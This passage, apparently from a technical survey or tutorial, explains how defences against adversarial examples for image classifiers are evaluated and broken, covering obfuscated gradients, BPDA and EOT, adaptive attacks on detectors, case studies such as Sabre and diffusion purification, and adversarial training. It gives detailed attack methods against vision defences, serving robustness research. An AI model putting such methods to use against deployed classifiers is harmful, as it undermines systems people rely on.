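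The remedy is to replace the troublesome step with a similar, smooth one on the backward pass only. Its name is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Many defences have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans the image and f classifies it. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that g does nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), where u = g(x).

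The real g still runs on the forward pass, so the attacker sees the defence's true outputs. When the three researchers used the stand-in on both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. The approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run. The gradient from one run describes a version of the classifier that the attacker may never meet again. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over many runs. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

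∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where E stands for the average. In other words, the average of the gradients is the gradient of the classifier's average behaviour, and that is what the attacker wants to change.

An attacker can defeat a randomised defence by sampling its random choices instead of trying them all. One defence for ImageNet classifiers resized each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at random in a frame 331 pixels wide, which gives 12,528 possible arrangements. Its designers had tested an attack on a small fixed set of arrangements, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sampled new arrangements at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

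Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, such as cleaning an image in many small steps. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the steps. Over 200 steps, a slope of 0.9 at each step gives a product of less than one billionth, while a slope of 1.1 gives about 190 million.

An attacker can avoid computing gradients through the cleaning step by rewriting the search problem. Suppose a defence cleans each picture by replacing it with the nearest one that a second network, called a generator, can produce from a short list of numbers z. The attacker searches over z instead of over pixels. The generator can already produce every picture found this way, so a perfect cleaning step would leave it unchanged, and the attacker can ignore that step when computing gradients.

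### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these remedies on nine defences from ICLR 2018. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks and came without proofs. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. These are the robust accuracies that remained, on the size limits that each defence's designers had chosen or similar ones:

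| Defence | Dataset | Masked gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
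| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when combined with adversarial training. The new attack replaced the jumps from 0 to 1 with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, which cut accuracy to zero for the encoding alone and to 30% for the combination. Adversarial training without the encoding did better than the combination. The combined network had trained on adversarial examples from a weak attack and was much less accurate against the stronger one.

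Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Attackers defeated it by averaging ten gradients at each step and fixing a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode.

Defense-GAN is the only defence that the attackers broke partly rather than completely. They found adversarial examples among the pictures its generator (described above) could produce, which would have defeated a perfect version of the defence. The real one cleans pictures imperfectly and altered these examples enough to spoil the attack. The attackers then used a stand-in on the backward pass and succeeded 45% of the time. The defence's remaining robustness depends on its imprecision and may not last, but this study did not reduce it further.

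The bottom two rows also show that a defence can be weak even if it doesn't obscure its gradients. The attackers could not push the accuracy of cascade adversarial training below the 16% its designers reported at a limit of 0.015, but plain adversarial training kept over 70% at that limit.

### Signs that an attack is failing

A tester can often spot masked gradients before working out what causes them, because they make attacks behave in ways that shouldn't be possible. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives five such signs:

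- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. The longer attack can do everything the shorter one can, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them, so knowing more should never hurt.
- An attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class.
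- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. The suggested test is to try 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate, even though the attacker now has more changes to choose from.

Thermometer encoding's original results already showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples made on another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues ran all of these checks on adversarial training before publishing it.

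Masking can also occur in networks without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on three of the networks, and for some inputs they failed even with no limit on the changes allowed. As in defensive distillation, rounding had made the computed gradients zero. The attacks worked when the researchers used a loss that compares the two logits directly. As far as they knew, all earlier examples of masked gradients had come from defences.

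The five signs can miss obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined defences that inject random noise into a network and objected that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as sufficient proof that gradients are sound, although it doesn't cover all existing cases. *Obfuscated Gradients* had already warned that the list might not cover every case. The absence of all five signs is therefore only weak evidence that the attack works, though the presence of any one is strong evidence that something is wrong with it.

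### Finding the fault automatically

A suspicious result doesn't tell the tester what to repair. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, wrote a program that monitors an attack as it runs and looks for six specific faults, each with its own remedy:

| Fault | What the program looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | A smooth stand-in on the backward pass |
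| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Averaging over randomness |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example along the way but returns a later point that fails | Returning the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or larger ones |
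| Transfer failure | The result fools the attacker's simplified model but not the real target | A loss that covers every part of the defence |
| Failure without limits | The attack fails even with no size limit | A different loss |

To save work, the tester first looks for the top two faults on a small sample of images, since either one would make a full attack pointless. After fixing those, the tester runs the attack on all the images and checks for the next three. If the program finds nothing and the attack still fails, the tester removes the size limit and tries a few images again.

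Silent success is a common programming mistake in which an attack finds an input that fools the classifier but doesn't return it. Pintor and colleagues found it in the versions of projected gradient descent in the four most widely used Python attack libraries. Each returned the last point the attack reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. This could make a defence look more robust than it was.

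The bottom two remedies are hard to automate because someone has to understand the defence well enough to write a better loss for it. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has no bugs.

### Sabre and the one-line fix

Experts can miss even obvious warning signs, as they did with a defence called Sabre. Diallo and Patras presented it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Sabre filters each input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. They reported that, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, it reduced the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%.

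Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of Sabre's published results were impossible. One chart showed about 93% accuracy against changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, which is enough for an attacker to turn every picture into the same grey square. On a dataset of spoken commands, Sabre's accuracy rose from 83.57% on unaltered inputs to 95.68% after a 20-step attack. Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model, a published checklist and screenshots from the Sabre paper, and asked for one sign of a flawed evaluation in each screenshot. GPT-4 identified both problems.

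The cause was a misuse of the stand-in technique. Sabre's filter was already smooth enough to give a useful gradient, but the test code replaced it on the backward pass with a stand-in that returned its input unchanged, which made the gradient less useful. After Carlini changed the one line of code responsible, robust accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0%. The same correction also reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

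Diallo and Patras then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them:

- The second version rounded its inputs, using a function that was meant to have a useful slope. Because of a mistake, the slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so the attack moved away from adversarial examples. This time Carlini added a stand-in, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST it succeeded 21% of the time, but a plain filter that turns every pixel black or white had already held attacks to 13% in 2017.
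- The third version rounded its inputs to a few fixed levels with no attempt at a useful slope, and appeared to be 90% robust on CIFAR-10. Carlini switched off the rounding while generating the adversarial examples and switched it back on to test them. Accuracy fell to 0%.
- The fourth version had no rounding, and the standard attack raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 4%.

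Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which could explain why it did better under attack. They accepted that harmful changes must exist at a limit of 0.5, but said this doesn't guarantee that any attack method will find them. That objection doesn't apply to the grey square, because an attacker can produce it without searching. Diallo and Patras also said that attacks that don't use gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose to ignore them.

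Carlini broke the first version by removing a substitute gradient and the next by adding one. BPDA, which uses such a substitute, helps when the true gradient is useless but weakens the attack when the true gradient is better, so a tester can't apply it by default.

### Checks in recent papers

Many newer papers report checks for masked gradients alongside their results. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with a slope measured directly. The testers move the image a tiny distance η in a random direction v and then the same distance the opposite way, and calculate

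(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η.

A correct gradient should predict this number. They tried ten directions per image and three values of η, and found only small differences between the predicted and measured values. They also checked that the gradients weren't close to zero. This check is necessary because a defence that rounds its inputs can pass the comparison with both numbers at zero. Even both checks may not be enough. Sabre's second version actually sloped the wrong way between the jumps in its rounding function, so a measurement over a tiny distance could have agreed with the misleading gradient.

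*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. The researchers replaced one defence's gradient with random noise and attacked again. The attack worked about as well as before, so the real gradient had helped it no more than noise did. They concluded that the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports masked gradients in the model it proposes. The model makes abrupt decisions, so gradients can't guide an attack. The researchers therefore attacked it through a smooth version, added an attack that uses no gradients, and reported the lowest accuracy that any single attack produced. This approach is sound, but it can still overstate robustness. If one attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 images and another succeeds on a different 300, the lowest accuracy is 70%, but the model withstands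 both attacks on only 40% of the images.

A defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) passed several of the usual checks. Because it makes random choices, the researchers averaged five gradients at each attack step. Its accuracy was 81.81% against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 76.63% against the randomised-defence version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Accuracy should be lower against the gradient-based attacks if the gradients are working, as it was here. Accuracy also kept falling as projected gradient descent went from 10 steps to 100, where it reached 76.10%. The researchers took the steady decline as a good sign, since the attack hadn't got stuck. But if accuracy was still falling at 100 steps, the attack hadn't finished, and the defence's true accuracy under attack is probably lower.

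*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines such checks in a program that screens a classifier before the tester runs a full attack. One of its measures, based on how well the classifier separates the classes internally, ranks defences in roughly the same order as AutoAttack and takes about a thirtieth of the usual time. When the program flagged masked gradients, it was correct 92% of the time. A tester would also want to know how many cases it misses, because a missed case leaves the score inflated.

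The same mistake also appears in privacy research. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a model's training data, such as the faces it learned to recognise, and many of them also follow gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had proposed defences that alter those gradients, then tested them with fixed attacks on fixed settings. Some of the defences had seemed to protect privacy without the usual loss of robustness, but much of that apparent exception disappeared once the attacks accounted for the altered gradients.

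## Designing an attack for one particular defence

A gradient attack can run correctly and still fail because its loss represents the wrong goal. If a defender adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, an attack that only tries to fool the classifier may produce images that the detector rejects. An adaptive attack takes such additions into account. To design one, the attacker works out what must happen for the whole defence to fail, then turns that into a loss that a gradient attack can reduce.

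### From the code to a working attack

In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry attacked thirteen published defences and described each attempt, including those that failed. Their procedure, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, goes roughly like this:

1. Read the paper and then the code, which shows what the defence really computes. In one case the code left out the sign operation that projected gradient descent normally uses, and the paper didn't mention it.
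2. Find the part that the defence depends on. One classifier combined four scores for each class, but only one of them differed much between classes. Attacking that one took accuracy below 5%.
3. Write a loss that is low only when the whole defence fails.
4. Start with the simplest attack on that loss, usually plain projected gradient descent, and add to it only when it fails.
5. If a check gives an odd result, find out why, change the attack and run it again.

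Most of the difficulty is in step 3. The four researchers call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. One way to test this is to imagine a search that always finds the best value of the loss. If the image it finds could still fail to fool the defence, the loss is wrong, and more steps or better gradients won't fix it.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

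- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the classifier alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and its weights.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, but has to train a copy on different data.

A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attacker's images has already failed, and one that stops a perfect-knowledge attacker will also stop a limited-knowledge one. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only when the detector passes the zero-knowledge test and fails the perfect-knowledge one.

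Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who used a stronger attack than the designers had. One detector, a network attached to the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of images from simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from the stronger attack and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

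Another detector worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a real image are almost always zero, and typical attacks change them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the same test found no difference between real and adversarial images.

For a perfect-knowledge attack on a detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial". Let Zᵢ be the classifier's logits for its N ordinary classes, and let D be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image. The merged network G has the logits

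Gᵢ(x) = Zᵢ(x) for the ordinary classes, and Gₙ₊₁(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max Zⱼ(x) for "adversarial", where n = N.

Suppose an altered cat picture has a logit of 6 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". If the detector's output D is 0.5, the "adversarial" logit is (1 + 0.5) × 6 = 9, which is the highest, so G rejects the picture. If D is −0.5, the "adversarial" logit is (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 3, so G classifies the picture as "dog". As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, G outputs an ordinary class only when the detector accepts the image. The attacker can therefore fool both networks with a standard attack on G that targets "dog".

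This attack worked every time against one detector on MNIST, and the average L2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against the inner-layer detector on CIFAR-10, the change rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible.

The same method failed against a detector that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The detector ran the network 30 times on each image and rejected the image if the scores varied too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The detector measured variation in softmax scores, which range over several orders of magnitude, so the attack's search could not balance fooling the defence against keeping the change to the image small.

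Carlini and Wagner then wrote a different loss. They fixed several versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and summed the ordinary attack loss over them. When every version assigns the image to the same wrong class, the scores vary little and the detector accepts the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first loss, they would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

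The dropout detector was still the best of the ten. It raised the change an attack needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, though people still could not see the change. Five of the other detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and one helped only on MNIST. Keeping the weights secret did not make the detectors effective either. Against one detector, an attacker with limited knowledge succeeded 98% of the time with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed without the defence.

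### Combining weak defences

An attacker can search for images that several weak detectors all miss, so combining the detectors may protect less than a defender hopes. If three detectors each missed a tenth of adversarial examples, independently of one another, all three would miss only one in a thousand, but that rate would not apply to images the attacker had chosen because they evade all three.

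He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner had tested, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. To attack the combination, they used the largest of the three outputs as D in the merged network. The average change needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no defence to 0.18 with the combined detectors.

The detectors also tended to miss the same images. Images made to fool only the detector that worked on pixels also fooled a statistical test of the network's last hidden layer 96% of the time, and the inner-layer detector 43% of the time.

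He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, a defence whose parts are meant to complement each other. It reduces the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and smooths the image, which removes large changes to a few. It then flags an image if the classifier's scores differ too much between the original and the squeezed versions. The attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, it needed an average change of 4.76 to beat the combination, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 with no defence. The researchers describe 4.76 as very small, but Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice changes of about 3.8 on these digits, so the defence had some effect there.

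On CIFAR-10, it took a change of 0.601 to fool the combined defence and 0.945 to fool colour reduction alone. Adding a second check can hardly make a defence easier to fool, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes. Rounding the colours removes the gradient, so the attack had to find by chance images that still fooled the classifier after rounding.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

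Detecting an altered image sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within a distance ε. Anyone can then build a classifier that never rejects and is correct on every version within ε/2:

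1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

To see why this works, take an altered image within ε/2 of the original. The search in step 2 must find an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which lies within ε/2 of the altered image. Whatever image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts an image under the wrong label, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

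The word "nearly" matters because the classifier is robust only to changes half as large, and nobody can run it. For a CIFAR-10 picture and an ε of 8/255, step 2 means searching up to about 10^2900 images. The theorem therefore leaves open whether practical detectors can succeed where practical classifiers fail.

Tramèr uses the construction to test whether detectors' reported results are plausible. It needs no extra training data, and evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A detector is therefore suspicious if its results imply a classifier far better than any known one, even if that classifier would be too slow to use. Of 14 published detectors, 12 failed this test. One had reported results equivalent to 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, while the best real classifier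 reached 30%.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, since its claims implied a classifier with 66% robust accuracy, below the 79% of the best real one. But an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The factor of two may still be useful to a defender. Among defences with proofs, the best classifier that Tramèr cites had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4/255, and a detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255. Being allowed to reject inputs roughly doubled the size of change that the defence could handle.

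### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 most designers knew they had to test against adaptive attacks, and nearly all of the thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* came with such a test. The four researchers chose the defences from leading machine learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and did not drop any because of the results. Their attacks reduced the robustness of all thirteen substantially below the reported levels. Twelve of the teams that had built the defences replied and confirmed the results.

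*The Odds are Odd* rejects an image if adding random noise changes the network's output too much. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog, with a "dog" logit 10 above the "cat" logit, and noise reduces that lead to 9 on average. The detector accepts the picture because the lead fell by only 1. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

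The detector caught ordinary attacks because they produce unusual images. Projected gradient descent raises the wrong class's score as high as it can, so an altered cat image might be classified as "dog" with a lead of 30, and noise might reduce that lead by 20. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just after the answer flips, so noise easily flips it back. The detector's designers had tried an attack that averaged over the noise, which made the wrong answer steadier but left its lead abnormally large.

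A successful attack has to produce a wrong answer with an ordinary lead. The researchers therefore took a real image xₜ of another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,

where z is the full list of logits. An altered cat then has nearly the same logits as a real dog. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more elaborate version of the defence, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the researchers also averaged this new loss over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, which is lower than the rate at which the detector flags ordinary images.

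*Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* was a harder case, and the researchers initially expected it to withstand attack. It uses a classifier and ten detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The classifier assigns an image to a class, and the system accepts the image only if that class's detector gives it a high enough score. The designers trained the detectors on adversarial examples and wrote an attack on the full system. Under that attack, the defence had 30% robust accuracy while rejecting 5% of ordinary images.

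Their attack first made the classifier give a wrong answer, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. That detector can be for a different class from the one the classifier chose. If the classifier calls a cat a truck and the attack raises the "ship" score, the "truck" detector still rejects the image, and the attack has wasted part of its permitted change.

The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time. It changed the image until the classifier chose that class by a small margin, then raised only that class's detector score. Trying all nine wrong classes, with 100 steps each, cut robust accuracy to 11%. A second version of the defence answers with the class that has the highest detector score, and an attack with a similar loss function cut its robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered the results by only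 about one more percentage point. These figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, but the defence's simple design gives some reason to think they are close to it.

The table shows five more of the defences, all on CIFAR-10 and at the size limits used in the new tests:

| Defence | Earlier robust accuracy | After the new attack | What changed in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image |
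| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed numerically unstable steps and targeted every wrong class |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Took larger and more numerous steps, then added a different kind of attack |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Included the defence's image mixing in each gradient |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Averaged gradients over 40 random choices |

The attack on ensemble diversity, a set of networks trained to disagree about the less likely classes, began without a new loss function. The defence's designers had run only ten attack steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Mixup inference, another defence, added almost nothing to its underlying classifier, which already had 42.5% robust accuracy.

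Some of these ideas may still be useful in a different form. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the design of error-correcting ensembles and added adversarial training suited to them. They report that these ensembles are more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ones.

### Why the earlier adaptive attacks failed

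Designers often tested a defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it enough. ME-Net deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image. The attack used to test it had the right stand-in for the reconstruction step but didn't average over the random deletions. The attack on mixup inference did average, but over the finished images from several failed attacks, which is unlikely to produce a successful one. Another team combined four goals in a single loss with no way to adjust their weights, so one goal could easily have dominated the others.

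*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests that papers about broken defences were partly responsible. They usually showed only the final attack, so readers could copy it but not learn how the attackers had arrived at it. A copied attack is a poor test because any given attack will fail against some weak defences. An attack adapted to one defence may be little better than a static test of the next.

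### Ensemble everything everywhere

Four years later, the same tools were enough to break a much-discussed defence. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that processes copies of an image at several resolutions, with random noise and shifts added, and uses predictions from many layers of one network. They had noticed that when an attack changes a network's final prediction from dog to car, the predictions from its intermediate layers often remain dog.

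A method called CrossMax combines these predictions. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest from any layer is 0. The final score for each class is one of its higher shifted scores, the third-highest in the released code, so a single badly fooled layer cannot determine the answer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on their classifier produced changes people could interpret, such as features of the target class. Other robust classifiers have this property, so it seemed to support the reported accuracies.

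In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked the original test by planting adversarial examples. In this method, the tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then runs the attack. An attack that misses these examples is too weak to measure robustness. The original attack found them for only 60% of images.

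The researchers then trained the defence with its official code, which gave somewhat lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the unreleased models in the original paper, and strengthened the attack step by step:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
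| Same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest early gain came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while preparing the attack images, then testing them on the real defence. CrossMax takes each class's score from a single layer, but the layer it uses keeps changing as the image changes, so its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by several points, but an error of that size is far too small to explain the fall in accuracy.

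Their first version wrongly reported that almost no robustness remained. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that each round of the attack measured its changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could exceed the limit of 8/255. The largest change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two and about 23.6/255 after three. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures above. They now recommend saving the finished images and using a separate program to check the size of the changes and test the images on the original defence.

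Fort also measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. This figure is preliminary and comes from the defender's own attack. It doesn't contradict the 13.6%, which is for a different model. Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because the altered images fool people too. A lecture audience mostly chose the same labels as the model, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, but they saw only those two images and had to choose from a short list of classes. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own changes to images were interpretable.

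### Cleaning images with diffusion models

Some defences are difficult to attack simply because computing the gradient takes a lot of computation. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps, and people mostly use it to generate pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an incoming image and then has a diffusion model remove it before classification. The added noise has to be strong enough to drown out the attacker's changes without destroying the picture's content.

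*DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles for an attacker: gradients that vanish or explode over the many diffusion steps, the memory needed to compute them, and the randomness of the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that BPDA, the usual stand-in for a cleaning step, assumes that the step brings adversarial images close to clean ones. Later tests found BPDA ineffective against diffusion models.

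DiffPure's designers computed full gradients and reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A re-evaluation, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), lowered this to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) then lowered it to 45.83%, on 512 test images, by using the full gradient with many more attack steps and more averaging over the noise. To save memory, the attackers stored only some intermediate results and recomputed the rest. Further steps and averaging didn't reduce accuracy any more, which suggests that this attack had reached its limit.

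DiffPure is too slow for real-time use, and testing it thoroughly takes a lot of compute. The attacks used to test *NADD* (2026), a newer diffusion defence, averaged gradients over 20 runs. Attacks on Ensemble everything everywhere kept improving up to about 100 runs. Testing a diffusion defence may require a different number, which its designers can find by adding runs until accuracy stops falling.

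An attacker may not need the target defence's gradients. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent and averaging to prepare images against one diffusion-based cleaner whose gradients were practical to compute. They then submitted the same images to eight other cleaning defences without querying them first. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual one, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

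Three of the eight defences in that average were easy targets, either simple filters or JPEG compression. All eight also used the same classifier, to which the attackers had full access. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because images prepared against weak cleaners transferred poorly to strong diffusion cleaners. If cleaning defences share so many weaknesses, a defender gains little by switching between them at random, because one altered image can defeat several.

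## Building a classifier that survives attack

Adversarial training attacks a network while it is still learning and trains it on the examples the attack produces. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the ICLR 2018 defences, it kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while most of the other defences fell close to zero. Most image classifiers that have withstood attack since then use some version of it. It works only if the attack used in training is strong, and even then the network loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

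### Training against the strongest attack available

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, a form that goes back to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1930s and 1940s:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, S for the set of permitted changes and E for the average over images. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the permitted change δ with the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker responds to whatever weights the defender has chosen.

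In practice, the training loop for CIFAR-10 looked like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
3. Run projected gradient descent from there against the network's current weights, for seven steps of 2/255.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
5. Take the next batch and attack again, now against the new weights.

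One random start per image is enough, because the attack starts from a different point the next time the image comes up.

Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which altered image is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If the attack has found the true maximum, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights at that image is also the slope of the worst-case loss, so adjusting the weights to move down that slope reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they aren't smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

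The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The MNIST network classified 89.3% of images correctly after 100 steps of projected gradient descent from each of 20 random starts, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

The network also has to be large enough, because a robust classifier's boundary must go around the whole box of permitted changes to each training image, rather than just separate the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against projected gradient descent, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every input, even though they could learn to classify well in ordinary training.

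### How a weak attack produces false robustness

The attack used during training finds inputs with high loss, but other inputs may have higher loss. Training reduces only the loss that the attack finds, which it can do by removing adversarial examples or by changing the network so that this particular attack misses them.

The shortcut that takes the least computation is to prepare adversarial examples once, on another network, and reuse them. These examples can be far too easy to classify. Seven-step attacks prepared on an ordinary network lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network only from 87.3% to 86.0%, while the same attack on the network itself lowered it to 50.0%. A network can also learn to label a fixed set of altered images correctly and still misclassify the same images when they are altered in other small ways. Mądry and colleagues note that projected gradient descent reliably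 finds adversarial examples for networks trained on examples borrowed from similar models.

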